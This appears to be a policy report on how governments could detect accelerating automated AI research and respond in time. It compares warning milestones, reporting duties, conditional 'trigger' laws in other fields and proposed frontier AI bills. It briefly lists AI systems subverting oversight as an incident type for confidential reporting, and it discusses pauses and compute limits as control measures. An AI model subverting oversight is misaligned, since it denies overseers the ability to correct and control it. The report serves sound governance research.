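A yearly average gives a late warning, as the third row shows. Progress over the previous 12 months includes the slower months at the start, so it does not reach twice the old amount until about month 15, when the current pace is already about five times the starting pace. Anthropic's policy avoids this delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and METR lists such forecasts among the material that Anthropic redacted.

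Anthropic's recent doubling does not mark the start of this 7.5-month period. The model assumes that AI does all the research, so better software immediately enlarges the whole research workforce. In August 2026, AI did about a quarter of Anthropic's research largely on its own, and people still limited the pace of the rest. Other causes probably also contributed to the speed-up. Anthropic's doubling is also relative to its pace in 2024 and 2025, whereas the model's is relative to the pace on the day of full automation.

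The record supports this distinction. If the clock had started in October 2025, Anthropic would have reached a tenfold pace by about June 2026, but METR's estimate for the year to October was still about twofold.

But the recent speed-up could shorten the warning time after a later milestone. The model starts with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, an estimate from before the speed-up. If efficiency were already doubling twice as fast when full automation arrived, every interval in the model would halve, and the warning time would fall from 7.5 months to less than four. A detection lag like the one between July and November 2026 would use up nearly all of that time.

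An effect milestone does not help with a safeguard that must be in place before full automation, such as protection against theft of the AI system that makes it possible. In the model, the pace of AI development doubles 9.5 months too late for such a safeguard.

### False alarms and gaming

A milestone can be common before an intelligence explosion and still be a poor predictor of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an explosion is 20%, and that a certain milestone would occur in 90% of the cases that lead to one and 30% of those that don't. Once officials observed the milestone, their estimate of the chance of an explosion should rise from 20% to 43%, so the milestone would be informative, but an alarm based on it would still be more likely than not to be false.

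Whether that matters depends on the response. A 43% chance easily justifies sending inspectors or asking for more data, but it is a weaker basis for stopping a company's research for a year. Adding conditions, as Anthropic did when it required AI to be a plausible cause, makes false alarms rarer. It also gives people more to dispute, and Anthropic's redactions include the evidence on cause.

More data may not settle such disputes. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. When AI takes over more tasks, the first group sees faster progress towards automating the rest, while the second sees AI finishing the easy tasks and nearing a limit. Officials could therefore have good evidence that a milestone has occurred and still spend months arguing about what to do. Better measurement would not remove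 this decision lag.

Companies may also try to influence the result. A developer that would face new duties at a factor of 2 has a reason to choose methods that give 1.9, and METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A company could keep a nominal human approval step so that less work counts as automated. A company that wants to impress investors may instead have a reason to seek a higher result.

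A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. This change may have been an improvement, since the current threshold covers acceleration before full automation, and METR had said Anthropic's earlier argument overlooked that. But if a legal duty depended on the threshold, the company should not be able to change it without a regulator's agreement.

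Using several measures makes them harder to game. A company can easily change how it counts AI-written code, but a large shift in spending from staff to computing power would be harder to disguise. Requiring the estimate itself, with its margin of error, would also help. Anthropic's public statement in August would have been far more informative if it had included the number.

### What reporting duties could change

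Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could speed up enormously inside companies while having few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside those companies. Existing reporting laws would not reliably reveal this. Chan and colleagues, in the paper on the intelligence explosion, find that current requirements either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

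Anthropic's reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment has some force, since publishing a successful research method could speed up other developers and make the problem worse. But a government can receive information that the public does not. In the metrics paper, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments on four subjects:

- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight
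- the distribution of computing power
- the share of research spending that goes on capital

They suggest that governments might collect some of these only as totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but it could hide one company's acceleration. METR's estimate, for example, was 1.9 for Anthropic alone but 1.4 for all developers together. A regulator looking for the first company to automate its research needs separate figures for each company.

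When companies must report matters as much as what they must report. If they report every quarter, with 30 days to prepare the report, officials learn of a change between one and four months after it happens. Requiring a report within two weeks of crossing a threshold would cut the longest delay from four months to half a month. In the feedback model, this could save up to 3.5 of the 7.5 months of warning.

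Even if companies have to report their figures, measuring a change of pace still takes time, and someone still has to check the figures. With 13 people, a regulator could keep a team the size of METR's at each of five companies. Finding these people would be harder than paying them, because AI companies compete for the same experts. The intelligence-explosion paper suggests placing independent auditors inside AI companies, and compares them to the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. These auditors could ask for new data immediately instead of waiting for the next report.

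### Which responses could still be in time?

The answer depends on how long the response takes once officials have the evidence. The table below tests five responses against two deadlines. For the third column, the response must be in force before agents can finish three-month projects, which stand in for full automation. The column shows how long a task agents could finish at the latest point that leaves time for detection and response, assuming that detection takes two months and task length doubles every 3.6 months. For the last column, officials respond after full automation, when the pace of AI development has doubled, and have 3.8 months before the pace reaches tenfold.

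| Response | Time needed after detection | Task length when the clock must start | In force before a tenfold pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order, with legal powers and text ready | 1 month (assumed) | About 7 weeks | Yes |
| Statute, at SB 53's speed | 12 months | About 35 hours | 8 months late |
| Agency rule, at Cato's median | 13 months | About 29 hours | 9 months late |
| Two-party treaty with inspections, at New START's speed | 23 months | About 4 hours | 19 months late |
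| Agency rule, at the typical speed of the EPA's air office | 30 months | About 1 hour | 26 months late |

**Emergency orders.** An order could come in time after any of the three kinds of milestone if a statute already gives officials the power and they have drafted the text. Without that power, they would need a new law. Congress has passed emergency laws within weeks, but only after visible disasters, not after warnings such as a rise in a benchmark score. A short order also suits uncertain evidence, because officials can let it lapse if the alarm proves false. It can require a company to stop or to admit inspectors, but it can't create trained inspectors or reliable tests.

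An ordinary agency rule would come far too late if the agency waited for a doubled pace. Waiting for a deployment milestone is little better. On the straight-line and S-curve extrapolations of Anthropic's figures, it leaves about four to twelve months after publication, and Cato's median for a rule is 13 months. To finish before agents could complete three-month projects, a rule of median length had to begin when agents were at about the level they reached in autumn 2026. A difficult technical rule had to begin in early 2025, when the best models could finish tasks of about an hour. An interim final rule could be quicker. The Obama administration issued one on preventive care four months after the law that authorised it, but even that would narrowly miss the tenfold deadline.

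**Statutes.** A legislature that moved as fast as California did with SB 53 would have to start about now to finish in time. Even then, a slightly faster trend or a single veto would make the law late. California had also spent nearly eight months of 2024 on an earlier bill that was vetoed. Congress has no comparable record on frontier AI. A legislature that waits for a measured doubling of pace after full automation has almost no chance of acting in time.

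Work on a treaty with inspections needed to start when AI agents could finish tasks of about four hours, a level they had passed by November 2025. This assumes the treaty would move as fast as New START, whose negotiators could build on decades of experience with inspections. If verification equipment took three years to prepare, work would have needed to start even earlier. Unless progress slows, no future milestone would come early enough to begin work on a verified limit on AI research. A political understanding or an emergency communication channel could still be ready in time, since Washington and Moscow had their direct link working ten weeks after they agreed to it in 1963.

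## How have rules agreed in advance worked in other fields?

A government that has agreed on its response in advance does not need to begin work on a law or treaty when a milestone arrives. Legislators have long used conditional rules of this kind for tariffs, waste disposal, abortion and public spending, and diplomats have used them for sanctions. Some rules took effect within a day of the triggering event, while later votes greatly weakened others.

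### The parts of a conditional rule

The US Tariff Act of 1922 had all the parts of a conditional rule. It let the president adjust import duties to match the difference between American and foreign production costs.

| Part | In the Tariff Act of 1922 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The existing duty does not match the difference in costs | Decision lag |
| Measurement | The Tariff Commission investigates costs and holds hearings | Detection lag |
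| Certifier | The president finds the difference and proclaims a new rate | Decision lag |
| Duty | Importers pay the new rate, at most 50% above or below the old one, after 30 days | Implementation lag |
| Default if nobody acts | The old rate stays | Who benefits from delay |
| End | The president changes or ends the new rate when costs change | How long a mistake lasts |

Agreeing on rules in advance removes most of the decision lag because legislators have already settled what will happen, though the certifier still has to make a decision. Implementation lag shrinks if the people affected prepare while they wait, or if the rule requires little preparation. Customs officers, for example, already knew how to collect a tariff.

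Neither step shortens the detection lag. A trigger doesn't produce the data it uses, so it helps officials see a problem sooner only if the law also requires someone to report that data. Liu lists trigger-based mechanisms as a remedy for both observational and institutional lag, but proposes a reporting requirement as a separate measure.

In the earlier invented example of warning time, a safeguard due within 18 months took 21 months. If a conditional rule replaces the 12 months of legislation with one month of certification, the safeguard takes effect after 10 months. If companies have also done half of the six months of preparation beforehand, it takes effect after 7 months.

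### The legal basis in the United States

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the US Supreme Court upheld a tariff rule that took effect only when the president made a specified finding. An 1890 statute let sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods into the country free of duty. It required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American products he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and it fixed the rates that would then apply. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. The Court held that Congress had made this law, and that the president only had to find and announce the event that brought it into effect.

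Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* notes that scholars still dispute whether this kind of fact-finding amounts to making law. One could argue that every law depends on such fact-finding. For example, a legislature sets a speed limit, and a police officer decides whether a driver has exceeded it.

The 1922 tariff gave the president more discretion. In 1924 President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued, arguing that nobody can establish production costs without using judgement, for instance when one process yields several products. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the tariff because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. It also accepted that Congress may leave a law's starting date to an official when the right date depends on future conditions.

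The government's lawyers in the same case pointed out that, because the statute capped each change, the president often needed to know only that costs differed by at least a certain amount. Similarly, applying any threshold requires an exact measurement only when the true value is close to it.

Conditions that involve a prediction are harder to defend. In 1934 Congress let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Opponents called this a guess about the future. In its *Curtiss-Wright* brief, the government replied that the president had to determine a present fact, whether a ban would help now. The Supreme Court upheld the embargo in 1936, but relied heavily on the president's special role in foreign affairs.

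The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power to the president in only one year, 1935. One of those statutes let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but did not say under what circumstances. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court kept its intelligible-principle test, which requires Congress to give the executive a principle to follow when using delegated power. Even the three justices who wanted a stricter test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) would have let Congress make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds. A clear conditional rule is therefore one of the safer ways for Congress to delegate.

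An agency that sets its own trigger under a broad, older statute has a weaker legal position. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. After *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can reduce both risks by writing the trigger and the duty that follows from it into the statute.

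There are also legal limits on who can certify that a rule's conditions have been met. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts whenever the forecast deficit was too high, and made the head of the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) responsible for the final calculation. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down that role because Congress could remove the official who was carrying out the law. Congress gave the job to the White House budget office in 1987.

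A certifier who answers to the president may be under pressure not to certify. The Supreme Court now allows presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, as Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Congress could limit this pressure by requiring certification whenever a published figure passes a set number, or by making the duty start on a fixed date unless an official finds it unnecessary.

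### Hazardous waste: a ban as the default

Congress used a fixed date in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Many legislators distrusted the EPA and expected it to miss its deadlines, so they wrote rules that would apply if it did. Lawyers call these provisions "hammers".

The law took effect on 8 November 1984. Its ban on putting solvents and dioxins in landfills or other land disposal sites would start after 24 months. A similar ban on certain other wastes, such as those containing cyanide or arsenic, would start after 32 months. The EPA could exempt a disposal method only by finding that a ban was not needed to protect health and the environment. Congress told the agency to divide the remaining listed wastes into three groups and decide on them within 45, 55 and 66 months.

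If the EPA missed either of the two earlier dates, a "soft hammer" applied. Companies could still put the waste in a landfill or disposal pond, but only if the site met the standards for new facilities, such as having double liners, and the company certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste. If the EPA missed the 66-month date, a complete ban on land disposal applied to every waste it had not dealt with.

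The default changed who benefited from delay. Companies normally gain time when an agency is late with a rule. Under this law, they could keep putting banned wastes in landfills if they first treated the waste to an EPA standard. Without a standard, they could not, so they had a strong reason to want the EPA to finish writing one.

The EPA issued the last of the five scheduled rules on 8 May 1990, according to its press release (1990). The complete ban would otherwise have applied that day. The agency had missed the earlier deadlines for some wastes, and the soft hammer covered those wastes until the EPA's 1990 rule set standards for them.

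Other deadlines in the same field had a worse record. By April 1988, 66 of the EPA's hazardous-waste deadlines had passed. GAO found that the agency had completed three of the four tasks backed by hammers, but only 24 of the other 62. Four hammers are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the difference is large. A separate GAO review of the 1986 amendments to the Superfund law on contaminated sites found that agencies and others had missed 35 of 62 deadlines.

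The hammers may also have drawn staff away from other work. GAO reported that the EPA put work with statutory deadlines ahead of cleaning up existing contamination, which had none. About 2,500 facilities might have needed a clean-up, and GAO thought the work could last until 2025. A federal appeals court struck down parts of the EPA's final rule in 1992, so the hammer did not protect the rule in court.

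Congress let the EPA delay a ban nationally for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat the waste. A company with a contract to build or obtain capacity could ask for another year, renewable once, so the full delay could reach four years. Any landfill or disposal pond that took the waste in the meantime had to meet the stricter standards, which kept some protection in place.

Kornbluh recommends similar defaults for a future AI agency. The hazardous-waste law is good evidence that defaults make an agency finish its rules, but not that they make it finish quickly, since the last rule under it came five and a half years after the law passed.

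### Abortion laws that waited for a court ruling

By 2022, thirteen US states had passed laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right it had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). The Court did so on 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The next table compares four of these states with three that passed new restrictions after the ruling.

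| State | How the law took effect | Date | Time after *Dobbs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Automatically, under a 2005 law | 24 June 2022 | Same day |
| Missouri | On certification, under a 2019 law | 24 June 2022 | Same day |
| Mississippi | Ten days after certification, under a 2007 law | 7 July 2022 | 13 days |
| Texas | 30 days after the Court's formal judgment, under a 2021 law | 25 August 2022 | 62 days |
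| Indiana | New law, signed 5 August 2022 | 15 September 2022 | 83 days |
| West Virginia | New law, passed 13 September 2022 | 16 September 2022 | 84 days |
| Nebraska | New law, signed 22 May 2023 | May 2023 | 11 months |

The comparison probably overstates what the trigger laws achieved, because states with large anti-abortion majorities were more likely to pass them and could have legislated quickly after the ruling anyway. Indiana took only three weeks longer than Texas.

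Nebraska shows what can happen when the majority is narrower. In April 2022, supporters of a trigger law that would have banned nearly all abortions fell two votes short of ending a filibuster. After *Dobbs*, the governor could not find enough votes for a special session. A six-week limit failed by one vote in April 2023, and a twelve-week limit passed the next month. Because they had not passed the trigger law in advance, abortion opponents waited 11 months after *Dobbs* for a much weaker law.

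Small ambiguities in the condition still caused delay. The Court published its opinion on 24 June but issued its formal judgment on 26 July. North Dakota's attorney general certified the ruling in June. A state judge held that this was premature because the Court had not yet issued its judgment, so the attorney general had to certify again. The judge then blocked the law under the state constitution the day before it would have taken effect.

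State courts suspended at least five of the thirteen laws during the summer of 2022. Kentucky's was back in force within about a month, but Utah's was still suspended more than two years later. Agreeing on a rule in advance doesn't prevent lawsuits, and because opponents often can't sue until the rule applies to somebody, the legal challenge may begin just when the government needs the rule.

A rule can also lose public support if it takes a long time to come into effect. In the 17 years before South Dakota's law took effect, the state's voters rejected two other abortion bans, in 2006 and 2008, that would have applied without a Supreme Court decision first. A conditional rule can be easier to pass because it doesn't burden anyone yet, so its passage is a weaker sign that people will accept the burden later. Requiring renewal every few years would test that support, but it would also give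 opponents regular chances to remove the rule.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Under the resolution's "snapback" clause, if a state in the nuclear deal reported a significant breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

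This clause reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China can normally veto new sanctions. Under this clause, they could stop sanctions only if the Council passed a resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

Britain, France and Germany reported on 28 August 2025 that Iran had breached the nuclear deal. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Six earlier UN resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, 30 days after the report. This returned 43 people and 78 organisations to the sanctions list, according to a UN note quoted in Iran International's *UN says reinstated Iran sanctions target 43 individuals, 78 entities* (2025). Governments then had to restore the measures in national law, as the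 law firm Covington explains in *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025).

The 30 days leave out most of the delay. Iran exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium in July 2019, more than six years before the European governments used the clause. International inspectors reported the breach within days, but the governments preferred to keep negotiating, and the clause let them wait. They used it less than two months before it expired in October 2025, so the expiry date probably did more to force a decision than the breach did.

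An earlier attempt to use the clause failed because it was unclear who could invoke it. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, arguing that the 2015 resolution still named it as a participant. Most of the Security Council disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

The 2025 attempt restored the sanctions but did not restore effective supervision of them. A committee of Council members oversees the sanctions with help from a panel of experts. Decisions and appointments require consensus, and Russia and China regard the snapback as invalid. By June 2026 the committee had not met or approved any of the eight experts proposed for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent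 monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

The sanctions still had some effect. In the first nine months, the committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, so at least some governments treated it as binding. But according to an editorial by the broadcaster VOA, the US government says Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 despite the arms embargo. No UN panel existed to investigate, because under the 2015 resolution the sanctions duties returned automatically but monitoring still required a vote.

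### Tightening the ozone treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in advance that they could tighten existing limits by "adjustment", without new ratifications. The protocol has no trigger, so under Article 2 a party must propose each adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can adopt it. The adjustment normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN sends out formal notice.

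At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment and an ordinary amendment on the same day, so the two can be compared directly. The adjustment replaced a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting gases with a complete phase-out by 2000, and took effect after eight months, in March 1991. The amendment, which added new chemicals and a fund for poorer countries, needed ratifications and took effect after 25 months, in August 1992. In November 1992 the parties adopted another adjustment, which brought the phase-out forward to 1996 for richer countries and took effect after ten months.

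The procedure therefore saved more than a year of implementation lag in 1990. It did not remove decision lag, since the parties still had to agree each time. Expert scientific reviews, which the protocol requires at least every four years, helped them agree by giving governments shared evidence before they negotiated.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol work only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. When governments wanted to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but barely affect ozone, they needed an amendment. They agreed on it in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. The United States did not ratify it until October 2022. A treaty that lets its parties adjust existing limits quickly can still be slow to cover new technology.

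### Automatic spending cuts

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 set up a congressional committee to find savings in the federal budget. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by January 2012, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Both parties disliked these cuts, which fell on defence as well as domestic programmes. They were meant to make failure so unattractive that the committee would reach a deal.

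The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress then postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total from $109 billion to $85 billion. President Obama ordered the cuts on 1 March 2013. In April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights. Within ten days, Congress passed and the president signed a law that let the aviation agency move money to end the leave.

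Congress then eased the limits on annual spending in four larger deals. The 2013 deal added $63 billion over two years, the 2015 deal $80 billion, the 2018 deal $296 billion and the 2019 deal about $320 billion. The condition was clear and the cuts needed no further vote, but Congress had imposed the rule on itself and could vote to relax it. Each time, a deal that spared both parties' favoured programmes could attract a majority.

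The 2011 law had some effect. The government cut spending in 2013, and later budget deals had to start from the lower spending limits. A 2% cut in Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors has lasted much longer. Congress suspended it during the pandemic but has extended it into the 2030s, partly because the expected savings help pay for other laws.

### Conditions that someone has to measure

The 1985 law on automatic cuts, the predecessor of the Budget Control Act, set falling deficit targets and ordered cuts if the forecast deficit for the coming year exceeded the target by more than a small margin. Officials could avoid cuts by making optimistic forecasts or by moving spending into a year they had already checked. In 1989, the government moved spending this way by paying the military a few days early. By 1990, the deficit was so far above the target that closing the gap would have required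 enormous cuts, and Congress abandoned the targets.

A measured condition can also go out of date without any manipulation. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefit begin automatically in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Few states reached the threshold in the recession of 1990–91 because the share of unemployed people claiming benefits had fallen, so Congress created a temporary programme instead. In late 2010, unemployment was still high but had stopped rising, which would have ended the extra weeks in many states, so Congress let states compare current rates with those of the previous three years instead of two.

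### Why some rules worked quickly

South Dakota's abortion law depended on a published court ruling, the Iran snapback on a letter to the Security Council, and the hazardous-waste bans on a date. Officials could see at once, without measuring anything, that each condition was met, so these cases provide little evidence about how a conditional rule performs when its condition takes a long time to detect.

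Naming a certifier helped only when the certifier wanted to act. Missouri's attorney general certified the *Dobbs* ruling on the day it came out, but three European governments waited six years to report Iran's breach. If the certifier may be reluctant, the hazardous-waste law is a better model, because its ban applied unless an official found a reason to stop it.

The quickest rules also required people to stop doing something, or restored rules that officials had applied before, so they needed no new equipment or expertise. Duties that depended on something that did not yet exist, such as treatment plants or a panel of experts, were delayed. Drafters can reduce this delay by funding and staffing the necessary bodies before the condition is met, and by letting them continue unless someone votes to close them.

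The automatic spending cuts failed for a different reason. A legislature can change its own law, however clear the law's condition is. A rule is more likely to last if repealing it requires the agreement of someone who benefits from the rule. The snapback had this protection because Britain and France could veto any resolution to lift the sanctions again. An ordinary statute has less protection, although a president who supports it can veto its repeal.

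A condition about AI research automation would have to be measured, mostly with data that the developers hold. In that respect, it would be more like the 1985 deficit targets than a court ruling or a fixed date.

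## Which conditional rules have been proposed for frontier AI, and would they be fast enough?

Frontier developers wrote the first conditional rules, known as *if-then commitments*, for their own models. For example, a company would promise that if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Several bills now before the US Congress follow a similar pattern but give the decision to officials.

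### What companies promised

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

A company can keep such a promise without delay if it has prepared. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. It had built the safeguards in advance and did not wait for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

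The policy also contained a more demanding promise, to stop training more capable models if the matching safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, less careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that, without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping becomes expensive, and a company can withdraw the promise at that point.

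Anthropic's point about rivals is a good argument for legislation, since a law can bind every company in a country at once. A law could also set the same thresholds for all of them. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's policy required safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a given threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. Similar models could therefore trigger a pause at one company but not at another.

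Companies have continued to make voluntary promises, including a "morally binding" accord with the White House in September 2026, as Kornbluh recounts. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats earlier commitments as a basis for federal rules. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and asked for binding government standards.

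### The public proposals compared

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. The proposals below vary widely in how far they do this.

The three most developed bills in Congress are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE the strongest in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The table uses the July 2026 text of FRONTIER (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

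| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What can happen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies | Officials block a model, limit the growth of capabilities or require human oversight | Almost none for emergency orders; 18 months for most other measures |
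| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Commerce Department, using independent verifiers | No release without approval | Approval comes before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Training with more than 10^26 operations; company size for the heavier duties | Commerce Department and licensed verifiers | Safety frameworks and audits; suspension if a catastrophic risk is imminent | 180 days for agency rules; 1 year for frameworks and audits |
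| AI Kill Switch Act | An AI system could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Department | Companies must take emergency action | As long as the department needs to decide |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of very large harm | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The court blocks release or use | 72 hours for an evaluator's report, then a court case |
| Senator Kelly's hazard levels | A model reaches a given level | Federal agencies and examiners | Safeguards that match the level | 6 months to publish the levels |
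| AI Futures Project's pacing options | A government decision to slow development | Government and outside auditors | A pause, or limits on computing power, research models or risk | Little for a pause; longer for the rest |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | European Commission | Risk assessment and incident reports | 2 weeks for the developer to notify the Commission |

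Hashim, Irwin and Ford count only SAFE as currently bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER bill, has not formally joined the revised one. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, so Congress has barely begun to consider it.

Senator Mark Kelly's plan, as Kornbluh describes it, would have technical and national security agencies define hazard levels for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) appears to set out the same plan. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The levels are based on the biosafety scale for laboratories, which requires stricter containment for work with more dangerous germs.

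The six-month deadline in Kelly's plan covers publishing the levels and a plan for implementing them. Making the safeguards binding could take longer. If it required an ordinary agency rule, and that rule took Cato's median time, the duties would start about 19 months after the law passed.

The Institute for Law and AI has suggested a different kind of trigger, under which some duties begin once AI tools can do the compliance work. Faster AI progress would bring these duties into force sooner. The main objection to paperwork duties, such as compiling incident reports, is their cost, so this trigger suits them well. It is less suitable for safety limits, since a model can become dangerous before compliance becomes cheap. Someone would also have to certify that the tools are good enough, and companies would have a reason to say they aren't.

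### Limiting the pace of AI research

Most of the bills try to make individual models safer. SAFE would also let officials limit how fast models improve. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to stay within set limits on capability growth or development inputs. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

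A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than one on capabilities. Officials need several months of test scores to establish that progress has sped up, but auditors can measure the use of computing power every day. A company also can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, so it might break a limit on capability growth by accident. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored about six points above Epoch's trend.

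Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer more specific designs in *How to pace the US frontier*. They work at or with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Their proposals are tentative, and they drafted them in less than a week.

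Under a **temporary pause**, companies would stop improving their frontier models, including internal ones. Officials could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could do this today with little preparation, but see it as a stopgap.

**Shares of computing power.** Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A company that had been using half its computing power to develop better models would have to cut that share by at least nine-tenths.

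Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then gain little by hiding capability research in that share, because its rivals could copy it. But publication could spread useful methods to developers the rule doesn't cover.

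**Older models for research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. At the current pace, the length of tasks that agents can finish grows almost sixfold in nine months, so this would keep automated researchers well behind the frontier. In November 2026, Anthropic could have used Claude Opus 4.6 under this rule, which it released in February, but not Fable 5.2.

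This rule would slow the feedback loop because companies would have to wait nine months before using each improved model for research. It would not limit the number of copies, so a company could still run more copies of an older model as its software became more efficient. Officials would also need to define when training finishes, since developers keep training the same model after its first release.

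Under **a cap on risk**, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and a company could continue only while it stayed below a limit. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if it works well, because companies could choose the cheapest way to become safer. But they concede that the risk estimates are subjective and therefore easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse. Their example limit is 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, which most people would surely find unacceptable.

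According to Kornbluh, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve their own successors. A ban would apply without a trigger, but the law would have to define self-improvement. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research largely on its own, so a court would have to decide when assistance becomes self-improvement.

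### From trigger to duty under two laws

California's SB 53 is already in force, so its duties can begin as soon as a developer meets the condition. Suppose a large company starts training a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to use more than 10^26 operations. The company counts as a frontier developer from that day. Training ends on 1 June, staff use the model internally for two months, and the company releases it on 1 August.

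By 1 August, the company must publish a report on the model's abilities and the results of its risk assessments. It must report any serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the company sends its first summary three months after internal use begins, officials will receive it on 1 September, a month after the public release.

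The duty to publish a safety framework can begin much later for smaller companies, because it applies only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passed that threshold in February 2027 would have no such duty until January 2028. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already passed it.

SB 53's duties apply almost as soon as they are triggered, but they mainly require developers to disclose information. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, though no official can use the law to stop a model.

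The SAFE AI Act would provide stronger powers, but much later. The current Congress is about to end, so this assumes that the sponsors introduce the bill in January 2027. It also assumes that the bill moves as fast as SB 53 did in California, which would be very quick for a contested federal law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Sponsors introduce the bill in the new Congress |
| October 2027 | The president signs it, and emergency orders become available |
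| January 2028 | Agents can finish three-month projects, if the current trend continues |
| April 2029 | Most other measures start |

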